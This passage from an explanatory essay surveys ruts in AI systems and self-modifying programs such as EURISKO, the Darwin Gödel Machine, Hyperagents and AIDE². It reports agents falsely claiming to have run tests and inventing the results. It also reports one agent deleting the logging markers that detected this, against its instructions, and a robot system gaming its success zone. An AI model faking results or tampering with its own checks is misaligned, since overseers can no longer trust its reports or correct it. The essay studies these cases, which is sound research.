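Here β sets how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. When β is small, a slight preference can become a habit. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 0.2 and β is 0.1, training makes the higher-scoring one e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, a split of 88 to 12.

This would be harmless if the small differences in score reflected real differences in quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and found that reward models agreed with people much less when the answers were of similar quality. Any judge's agreement would fall on similar answers, because there is less difference to agree about, but these are also the cases where the formula turns noise in the scores into a strong preference. Jiang and colleagues do not settle what causes the sameness,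 and they list shared training data and the reuse of text from other models as other possible causes.

Adding randomness is the obvious remedy. Language models have a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model chose the river 80 percent of the time and something else 20 percent, a temperature of 2 would change that to 67 and 33. Real models apply the setting word by word, so raising it too far produces nonsense before it produces new ideas. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to keep text coherent at high temperatures, and 61 percent of pairs still passed 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one had shown that the method increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

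Changing the request worked better. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to think of the metaphor most models would choose and pick a different one. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35. Their measure of the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar pattern for product ideas: telling models to "think outside the box" brought moderate gains, but the ideas remained similar overall. Warnings seem to help models about as unevenly as they helped Luchins's subjects.

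### Networks that stop learning

A self-modifying machine that kept training its own weights would face a different kind of rut. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary neural networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines plasticity as a model's ability, after long training, to improve on new data within a fixed amount of further training. By this definition, a network can lose plasticity even if it remembers its old tasks perfectly.

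*FIRE* (2026) lists the warning signs that a network is getting stuck. Some units go dormant, giving almost no output whatever the input, so training has nothing to adjust. The network's internal descriptions of its inputs become more alike, and its weights grow. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) explains that growing weights shrink the effective size of each learning step. Many networks rescale their signals between layers, so doubling all the weights in a layer leaves its output unchanged. Training then makes a correction half as large to weights twice as large, so each step turns the weights only a quarter as far as before. By the same arithmetic, a network whose weights have grown tenfold learns at a hundredth of its original rate.

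Dohare and colleagues proposed continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to keep a supply of fresh ones. Later researchers have tried pulling all the weights partway back to a fresh start, penalising large weights, and raising the learning rate again after it has decayed. Each reset risks erasing something useful, so these methods have to balance retaining old knowledge against the ability to learn.

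The problem may also be milder outside the laboratory. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports much less loss of plasticity when tasks change gradually than when they switch abruptly, as they do in the standard experiments. A machine that trained a new successor from scratch would avoid the problem altogether, but starting again would take more computing.

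### The Go program that ignored a ring

KataGo is a Go program that learned largely by playing against itself, like AlphaGo Zero, and it plays far better than any person. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker leads KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the ring, and loses all of it.

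The attack still won when KataGo took ten million search steps per move. Search relies on the program's own judgement of the positions it reaches, and KataGo misjudged rings. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developers then trained it against the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that a retrained attacker could still win. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-made positions containing rings, alternating rounds of training the attacker and the defender, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were further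 variations on the ring.

The alternating rounds are close to what a self-improving machine would do, which is look for a weakness, train it away and look again. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the training needs more variety and that a defence against one attack needs to work better against similar attacks.

An opponent that could practise against a frozen copy of a person for millions of games might well find human blind spots too, but no person has ever faced one. A person usually notices after losing the same way twice, but KataGo's weights don't change between games, so it will keep losing the same way until someone retrains it.

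### Checking one's own work

A machine that found its own errors could start to escape its ruts without outside help. In intrinsic self-correction, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it without being told whether the first answer was right. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way, and some answers got worse.

The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right, and its review repairs a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Its new accuracy is

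*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

A model that starts at 90 percent accuracy and repairs 30 percent of its mistakes gains 3 points, but it loses that gain if it also spoils one in 30 of its right answers. A more accurate model therefore has to review its answers more carefully.

Later work is less discouraging but mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction, especially on problems with several steps. The gains appear even without outside information but are steadier with it. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-criticism as brittle and useful mainly to large models that already reason well. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models did not improve even with help from an oracle, an always-correct source that a model correcting itself would not have. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that its title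 question has no general answer because the effect depends on the kind of task.

*SC-Captioner* (2025) notes that training that rewards models for good revisions over several rounds has improved their self-correction in mathematics. Another study that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite found that models were poor at locating errors in their reasoning but good at fixing them once told where they were. Ruts are harder to locate than arithmetic errors because a familiar solution still looks right on a second reading.

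### Where the ruts come from and what removes them

These ruts have different causes, and a remedy that works on one may do nothing for another.

| Rut | Main cause | More randomness | More models | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous answer to an altered problem | Human text | Helps if something can check the answers | Helps if they learned differently | Helps, at least for known cases |
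| The same few ideas | Human text, probably sharpened by ratings | Helps a little | Helps little so far | Probably helps if the ratings reward variety |
| Long reasoning that drifts back to the familiar | Probably training for long reasoning | Unclear | Helps if they reason differently | Unclear |
| Loss of plasticity | Long training on changing tasks | Resetting some units at random helps | A fresh model avoids it | Starting again removes it |
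| Blind spot in Go | Training by self-play | Does not fix the faulty judgement | Helps little, since other programs share it | Stops known attacks only |

When people imagine a machine redesigning itself, they worry least about the ruts it picks up from human text, but those are the hardest for it to detect. The text contains the famous riddle thousands of times and the altered one never. To remove the bias toward the familiar version, somebody has to think of the missing cases and supply them.

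Adding models helps only as far as they differ. If three models each fall for a trap half the time and their errors are independent, all three fail together in one case out of eight. If they share a rut, they fail together in half the cases. The similarity that Jiang and colleagues found across companies, and the failure of debating copies in Chen and colleagues' medical test, suggest that current models are closer to sharing a rut than one would expect from their number.

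Ruts caused by training should be easier to remove, because a machine or its builders could change the training. But the training that produces a rut is often useful in other ways. Models solve the unaltered competition problems through long reasoning, and self-play made KataGo superhuman. Jang and colleagues could not say which part of the training for long reasoning causes the rigidity, so nobody yet knows how to remove the rigidity without losing the benefit.

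The last kind of rut affects any learner that can't examine most of the possibilities, as with the puzzle of 30 water jars. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so any player, human or machine, has to judge nearly all of them by their resemblance to familiar ones, and some of those resemblances will be misleading. Retraining can correct the misjudgment of any one position, and a better design can make such mistakes rarer, but neither can remove them all.

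## What has happened when systems rewrote themselves

KataGo's developers decided when to retrain it and what to train it on, but a few other programs have chosen and made their own changes. The best-known early one dates from around 1980. These programs' records show which bad habits self-modification has removed so far, and how much the results depend on the parts a system cannot change.

### EURISKO

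In the 1970s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics by applying heuristics, such as trying a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM started from simple ideas about sets and reached numbers and prime numbers, after which it found less and less of interest. Lenat thought that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for these later subjects, and that the program needed to invent new ones as it went. He built his next program, EURISKO, to do that, and described it in 1983.

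EURISKO stored its heuristics, or rules, in the same form as its other concepts. Each rule was a record with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth. A rule that altered concepts could therefore also alter rules. The program worked through a list of tasks, starting with the most promising. For each task, it applied the rules that fitted, tested any new concepts or rules that resulted, and adjusted the worth of the rules responsible. Rules with a high worth had more influence on what the program did next.

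Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament in *Traveller*, a science-fiction game in which players spent a trillion credits on warships under a long rulebook. The program ran simulated battles between its designs, and Lenat reviewed the results and removed bad ideas. EURISKO settled on a large number of slow, heavily armed ships, unlike the fleets experienced players favoured, and won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982. EURISKO appears to have avoided a rut that held its human opponents, though Lenat put his own share of the credit at about 60 percent.

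The worth scores were a weak point. One new heuristic's score quickly rose almost to the maximum, which puzzled Lenat until he found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Another new heuristic classed all the rules the program had written as bad and began removing them, and one of the first it removed was itself. To fix such problems, Lenat made a small core of the program that the rules could not change.

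Progress still slowed. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a programming language whose building blocks are close to those of the mathematics AM explored. One program checked whether two lists were the same by comparing their first items and then repeating this for the rest. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a program that checks only whether the lists are equally long, which is a step toward the idea of number. Small changes to such short programs often produced something meaningful. Heuristics took much more code, and a small change to one usually produced nonsense. EURISKO reduced this problem by storing each rule in smaller parts. But Lenat and Brown concluded that a program of this kind makes discoveries only while small changes in its notation correspond to sensible changes in meaning.

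### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A language model trained on human code suffers less from that problem, because most of the edits it proposes are at least sensible code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this. It takes its name from the Gödel machine but replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

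1. Choose a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. Show a language model the parent's code and a record of its work on a task, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the resulting child on coding tasks.
5. If the child still works, add it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

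The system could change the agent's code, but the language model, the tests, the way of choosing parents and the instructions in the second step stayed fixed.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain about two-thirds as large. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing parts of files, and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them. Final scores were lower in two comparison runs, one in which the starting agent did all the editing and one without the archive.

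The archive helps when any one change to the best version so far would make it worse. An older, weaker version might be two changes away from something much better, but a system that edits only its best version and keeps only improvements will never find those changes. With an archive, the system can still modify the older version and then build on the result, even if that result scores badly. This partly answers the objection that selection can't make improvements that need several changes at once.

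*Hyperagents* uses a rule for choosing parents that is similar to the original one. Each agent gets a weight, and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

Here *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive. Suppose *m* is 0.40. An agent that scores 0.40 and has nine children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that scores 0.30 and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is about five times as likely to choose it. The rule favors high-scoring agents but gives less weight to those the system has already tried to improve many times.

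The DGM also had trouble with credit, as EURISKO did. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, and made up the results. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix this, and measured the fault using markers that the scaffold added to its log whenever an agent actually used a tool. One agent removed the code that produced the markers, against its instructions, and the detector then reported success. The researchers could trace the change because the archive contained every version.

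### Making the improver editable

The DGM's second step uses a fixed prompt to ask for an improvement, which limits what the system can become. The DGM can still get better at improving itself, because it practises coding, and editing its own code is a coding task. That wouldn't work for an agent that practised something else. Zhang and colleagues give the example of poetry, where writing better poems would not make an agent better at changing its own program.

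They therefore put the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes, the improver, into one program, called a hyperagent, that the improver can edit. The improver started with only a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It could change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the language model. The language model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents stayed fixed.

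The researchers tried the system on two tasks outside coding. In one, an agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the scoring rule by which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised on walking and were then tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs of 100 rounds, measured on held-out tasks.

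| Version | Predicting acceptance | Designing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver fixed at its starting version | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros in the first column make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would get about half of the decisions right. The more useful comparison is with the DGM that people had adapted by hand, which the full system outscored on both tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. The result is still notable because the system found on its own roughly what the researchers had to add to the DGM.

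In the run without an archive, each new version replaced the previous one even if it was worse, so one bad edit could ruin every version after it. That run therefore doesn't show whether keeping an archive is better than always editing the best version.

The code the system wrote for itself shows what it learned about improving. The system added code to record scores across versions and calculate whether the recent average was rising. It also added a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it noted that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced, and it suggested combining the two. After a later version accepted 94 percent of papers, it described the change in another entry as an over-correction.

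### A research agent that stopped being greedy

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied self-modification to a research agent in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. The agent receives a program and a measurable goal, such as a more accurate prediction, and tries one version of the program after another until it has used up a fixed budget. A second agent rewrites the first one's code. The system, called AIDE², keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent gets a higher average grade on a set of tasks, measured on data that the agent never sees while it works.

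In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four held-out benchmarks. One of them, on weather forecasting, was unlike anything the system had used to choose which rewrites to keep.

The change most relevant to mental ruts was in how the agent searched. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its later attempts descended from one early draft, much like the chess players who kept returning to the smothered mate. The final agent divides its drafts among five styles, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and uses a formula that balances what has worked against what it has tried least. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution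 in a different style. The machine therefore made itself less likely to get stuck by rewriting its own ordinary code.

Other changes were less impressive. The final agent shortened its prompts, which had grown with the history of each run, by a factor of about 50 on two of the benchmarks, leaving more of the budget for trying things. It also had a rule against choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. They say it is unclear which parts of the final agent produce its gains.

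They also tested how often the agents cheated on a kind of task that had played no part in selection. Each agent sped up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the speedup held up in a real training run. The starting agent cheated in 55 percent of cases, the final agent in 32 percent, and the engineers' agent in 39 percent. With only 38 cases, the final agent's lead over the engineers' agent amounts to about three cases, but its improvement over the starting agent is larger.

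The final agent also patched one of the scoring scripts, which had crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The repair was legitimate, but the DGM agent that removed the markers had the same kind of access, which allows a system to damage its scoring code as well as repair it.

In the main run, AIDE² could change the research agent but not the agent that did the rewriting, which the engineers had built. Two language models, the tasks, the budgets and the rule for keeping a rewrite also stayed fixed. The main run therefore did not test recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, in which each round makes the system better at the next improvement.

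### Choosing changes by reading the code

All these systems depend on test scores. The closest attempt at the self-examination that the argument for redesign imagines is ELITE, which Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, published in November. It uses no task scores while it changes itself:

1. The system reads its own source code, identifies several weaknesses and proposes a specific change for each.
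2. It makes each change separately, on its own copy of the current version.
3. Simple checks remove copies that don't compile or can't run.
4. The system compares the remaining copies, looking for changes that work together, overlap, conflict or add needless complexity.
5. It writes one new version that combines the compatible changes, and keeps it if it passes a stricter set of the same kind of checks.

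On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the agent's score rose from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. A DGM reached 86.7 percent on the same tasks, a difference of less than one task. ELITE took about a ninth of the time because it did not need to run its candidates on the tasks. When the researchers removed the simple checks, performance fell sharply.

This is the best evidence so far that a system can improve itself by reading its own design. It works because a scaffold is written in a language the model can interpret, unlike the model's weights. The result doesn't show that the system discovered anything new about building agents. The model was trained on a great deal of text about good coding tools, and it may only have added ones that the simple starting agent lacked.

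| System | What the system could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its concepts and heuristics | A small protected core |
| DGM | The agent's code | Language model, tests, choice of parents, request for improvements |
| Hyperagents | The code of the agent and of its improver | Language model, tests, number of rounds, choice of parents in the main experiments |
| AIDE² (main run) | The research agent's code | Language models, improver, tasks, budgets, rule for keeping rewrites |
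| ELITE | The agent's scaffold | Language model, basic checks |

None of the four modern systems changed a language model's weights, so any ruts the model had learned from human text or from training remained. A better scaffold can work around some of them, as AIDE²'s new search method does. But the same model proposes the changes to the scaffold, and it is unlikely to propose a fix for a habit it does not identify as a problem.

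### How much of the gain is luck or extra spending

A system that keeps whatever scores highest can seem to improve when it doesn't. Suppose that none of its proposed rewrites makes any difference. Scores still vary by chance, so the first rewrite has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting version. The next has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best of the three so far, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what follows. After 99 useless rewrites, the system will on average have kept

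1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

of them. If the errors follow a bell curve, its best score will also look better than the starting score by about 2.5 times the typical error of one measurement. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't in practice.

AIDE² made 99 proposals and kept seven. By the same arithmetic, a run of 99 useless proposals would keep seven or more about one time in ten. Srikanth and colleagues' two further completed runs kept two and four. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence of progress. The results on the four held-out benchmarks are much stronger evidence, because the run did not use those benchmarks to select rewrites.

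Chen and colleagues audited how often researchers make such checks. They searched for papers on recursive self-improvement posted up to 17 October 2026 and found 114 that ran and evaluated a system that improved something. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. In 60 percent of those 90 papers, they tested the result on tasks not used to choose among versions, and in 22 percent they ran the whole process at least twice and tested each result. These shares are probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and in a random sample that a person also classified, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. In that sample the two shares were 45 and 14 percent.

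Several cases in the audit show how large the gap can be between the score a system works on and what it was meant to improve:

- The Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the DGM, rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on the 60 tasks it evolved on. On two held-out benchmarks its scaffold gained 10.0 and 13.3 points.
- A robotics system accepted change after change that passed its tests, but the target task never succeeded in 123 rounds. The system had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the zone that counted as reaching the object.
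- In a study where a model learned from its own judgement, the share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

The last case is a rut in the judge, and adding other judges helped little because they shared it.

Extra computing can also explain a gain. If an agent solves a task 30 percent of the time and a reliable test identifies the successful attempts, three attempts will solve it 1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent of the time without any rewriting. An evolved scaffold should therefore be compared with the original scaffold given the same total computing budget for more attempts. Of the 90 studies in the audit, 78 compared their system with something, but only 33 did so at a matched budget.

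AIDE² avoids part of this problem because every version of the research agent had the same budget for each task, so its gains came from using the money better. But a complete comparison would also include the computing used in the eight days of searching. That might be a small part of the total for an agent that thousands of people will use. For a single problem, though, more attempts could easily be a better choice than the search.

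### Failures that outlive the tests they passed

An archive lets a system return to old versions, but it also keeps old judgements about them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens when those judgements go out of date. Their programs decided whether a user was allowed to do something. The starting program checked the user's permission every time, which was slow. Language models then rewrote the programs to be more efficient, often by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's local record changed.

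The shortcut was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission without altering the local record. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe because they kept granting access after permission had been withdrawn, although every one of them had passed all the earlier tests. The slow original program was still correct in every case.

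This is close to Luchins's last water-jar problem, in which a rule that had always worked stopped working. People who kept using the rule had not seen it fail, but many of these systems kept the program even after new tests exposed its failure. In an experiment with 48 separate histories of rewriting, the systems ranked their archived programs by the scores earned before the change, which came after the eighth round of editing. In 22 histories, all with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, an unsafe program still ranked first at round 100, although the archive also contained a correct one.

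Retesting the archive under the new rules solved most of the problem. With the refreshed scores, the systems chose a program that passed all the original tests in each of the 48 histories. On independent tests with new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, because the refreshed scores reflected only failures that somebody had written a test for.

In another experiment, retesting only the program that the next edit would start from did not change the number of unsafe programs in use. Retesting the program in use left no unsafe programs in use, as measured by the original tests, even when the system kept editing an unsafe one.

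The researchers also found that failures could persist when the rules had not changed. If the current program and all the proposed replacements fail their tests, many systems keep the current program because no candidate has beaten it. In the cases where this happened, keeping it never restored safety, while going back to the correct starting program always did. The system had detected the fault, but no part of it was responsible for stopping the faulty program.

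When a program had gone wrong, the language model usually produced a safe program more often if asked to edit the original version than if asked to repair the faulty one, though the advantage varied between models. A model that starts from a bad solution may stay close to it, as the medical models in the last section stayed with their first diagnosis.

These were small programs in a controlled setting, and the researchers deliberately introduced the change that broke them. Even so, systems that retested everything, or returned to a version that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that needed over 43 percent fewer resources to run than the original.

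### Whether the improver gets better

An agent that performs better is not necessarily better at improving agents. When the agent and its improver change together, the record of a run can't show which of them produced the gains. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that have the same score. Any improver, good or bad, can add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If a run happens to use its early improver on A and its later one on B, the later improver will seem eight times as effective, although the two are equally good. An improver's gains can also shrink even as it gets better, because the agent is nearing the top of the scale.

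A swap test separates the two:

1. Take an early version of the improver and a later one.
2. Give each of them an identical copy of the same starting system.
3. Let both spend the same budget on improving it.
4. Compare the results on held-out tasks.

Of the 90 studies in the audit, 26 claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget. Another 3 used identical starting points but did not say the budgets were equal, and 7 compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it could not. That last comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile, but not that the later improver is better, because the two runs soon have different agents to work on.

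In three of the four proper tests, the later improver did better than the earlier one. In the test of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to the score of a copy of an agent, and the updated one added 7.2. The fourth test was of STOP, a program that improves the code it uses to improve code. Its self-improved version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not when it ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The language model, which stayed fixed, seems to have limited STOP's gains.

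Srikanth and colleagues ran the same kind of test, which they call the ignition test. They took an agent that AIDE² had produced about halfway through its run and had it do the rewriting in place of the engineers' agent. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. On average, the self-improved agent ended at 0.780 and the engineers' agent at 0.782. The self-improved agent seemed to get there sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because three runs each are too few. They could not justify the cost of more runs.

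*Hyperagents* provides the clearest positive result. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robot rewards, and gave them a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improver and let it modify the grading agent for 50 rounds. Chen and colleagues did not count an earlier form of this experiment as a swap test, because the researchers had moved the grading agent along with the improver. The November 2026 version moves them separately:

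| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The improver only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver, so it had learned something about improving that carried over to an unfamiliar subject. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver that had learned to check the format would immediately raise the score a lot.

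The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which both improvers could keep changing, the run that began with the experienced hyperagent reached 0.64 and the run that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience saved time but did not clearly lead to a better result. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains become harder near the top of the scale. Their best agent, which began from an existing human-made grader, reached only 0.70.

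These results bear on Yudkowsky's question about whether each improvement makes more than one further improvement possible. To show that it does, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that each new improver beat the last by a larger margin. A single successful swap shows only that one generation was better than an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In AIDE²'s main run, the accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up. A speedup was very unlikely in that run, though, because the same agent did all the rewriting.

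## How many possible outcomes can people and machines run through?

A machine doesn't have to modify itself to think through more futures than a person can. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. IBM estimated that Kasparov examined about three. But chess is only one, very well-defined case, and a count of positions per second doesn't distinguish between how fast one line of thought runs, how many lines run at once, and how many outcomes a thinker gets through before having to act.

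### How far ahead people look

People are poor witnesses to their own thinking, so researchers infer how far ahead they plan from the moves they choose. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to search completely. The researchers wrote a program that chooses moves roughly as a person might:

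1. It scores a position quickly by counting certain patterns of pieces, and randomly overlooks some of them, as an inattentive player would.
2. It imagines possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and drops the ones that look bad.
3. It extends whichever line of play looks best for both sides so far, and repeats this until it stops.

They then adjusted the program's settings until its choices matched each player's as closely as possible. They used the length of the program's best line to estimate how many moves ahead that player looked, counting both sides' moves. The estimate came to between four and six.

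This figure is probably an overestimate. The program often keeps searching after its decision is unlikely to change, whereas people tend to stop. A version that stopped sooner gave a lower figure, as did earlier studies and the players' own accounts. Players also plan the later moves in a line only loosely. The program predicted a player's exact move 41 percent of the time, which is far better than chance, but people could still be thinking in some other way.

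Thirty people played over five sessions, and by the last one they were planning about one move further ahead. Their ratings rose by 90 points, and the researchers attribute 36 of those to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds a move added roughly half a move of depth but did not make people play better.

People look less far ahead in a game they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants, and asked 238 people how likely the first player was to win. The program that best matched their answers simulated about six complete games, looking only one step ahead at each move. It accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as any model could, given how consistent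 those judgements were. A program that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65 percent. The simpler program evaluated about one five-hundredth as many positions and still made reasonable judgements.

Some decisions seem to rest on even fewer imagined cases. In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) discuss an experiment in which people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible estimate from real baking times. Individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had remembered or imagined only one or two cakes. Differences in what people know about cakes could also produce this spread, but when researchers asked the same person to guess twice, the errors in the two guesses were independent, as they would be if the person had drawn a separate sample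 for each guess.

Using so few samples can make sense when time is short. Under Vul and colleagues' assumptions, someone choosing between two options will be right 67 percent of the time after one sample, 70 percent after three and at most 75 percent however many they draw. If acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample, and a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, drawing one sample per decision gains the most over time.

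These figures cover only thinking that shows up in a choice. Some human simulation is faster and probably unconscious. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, each respond to a particular place. When a rat pauses at a fork, these cells can fire in the order of a path it has not yet taken, and van Opheusden and colleagues cite studies that link this activity to planning. A sequence of many steps may last only about a tenth of a second. Brain recordings in people have found similar sequences, with about 40 to 50 milliseconds between items, or roughly 20 steps a second. Nobody knows how many of these sequences simulate a choice and how many help store memories. If even a modest share are simulations, people consider more outcomes than they notice.

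### Ten bits a second

The best-known figure for the speed of human thought comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, who put it at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To measure a person's rate, they ask how many different things the person could have done in the time available, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. An advanced typist types two words a second, at about five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

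2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

Other activities give similar results. A champion who solves a Rubik's Cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ positions, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. The record holder at memorising random zeros and ones learned 1,467 of them in five minutes, or about 5 a second. The eyes alone take in more than a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister call the gap, a factor of about 100 million, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

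The critics mostly dispute what the number covers. Zheng and Meister's own list ranges from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45. Estimates for speech depend heavily on whether sounds or words are counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites 39 bits a second for sounds and 13 for words. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the measure counts only what changes the outcome of the task, so pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing.

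The findings on conscious tasks leave out much of what the brain does without attention. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called them "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, 2025, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*).

A bigger difficulty with using this measure to assess the claim about simulation is that it counts only choices, not the thinking behind them. Deep Blue took about three minutes per move and had perhaps 35 legal moves to choose from, so each choice carried about 5 bits. That is around 0.03 bits a second, more than 300 times slower than the typist, even though Deep Blue was examining over 100 million positions a second. We therefore can't infer how many outcomes a person considers from the figure of 10 bits a second.

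It does fit with a limit on how many things people can deliberately think about at once. Zheng and Meister ask why people can do only one thing at a time when their senses handle thousands of items in parallel. Scientific American reports that they suspect the low rate is related to the brain's need to switch often between tasks and combine information from different circuits, an idea nobody has yet tested properly.

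### Four kinds of machine simulation

Machines simulate in several ways, and their speeds differ so much that no single rate describes them all.

| What the machine simulates | System and date | Hardware | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game positions | Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 special chess chips | 100–200 million positions a second |
| Game positions | Stockfish, 2018 match | 44 processor cores | 60 million positions a second |
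| Game positions | AlphaZero, 2018 match | 4 specialised AI chips | 60,000 positions a second |
| Physics, for training a robot hand | OpenAI, 2018 | 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors | 17,500 hours of practice an hour |
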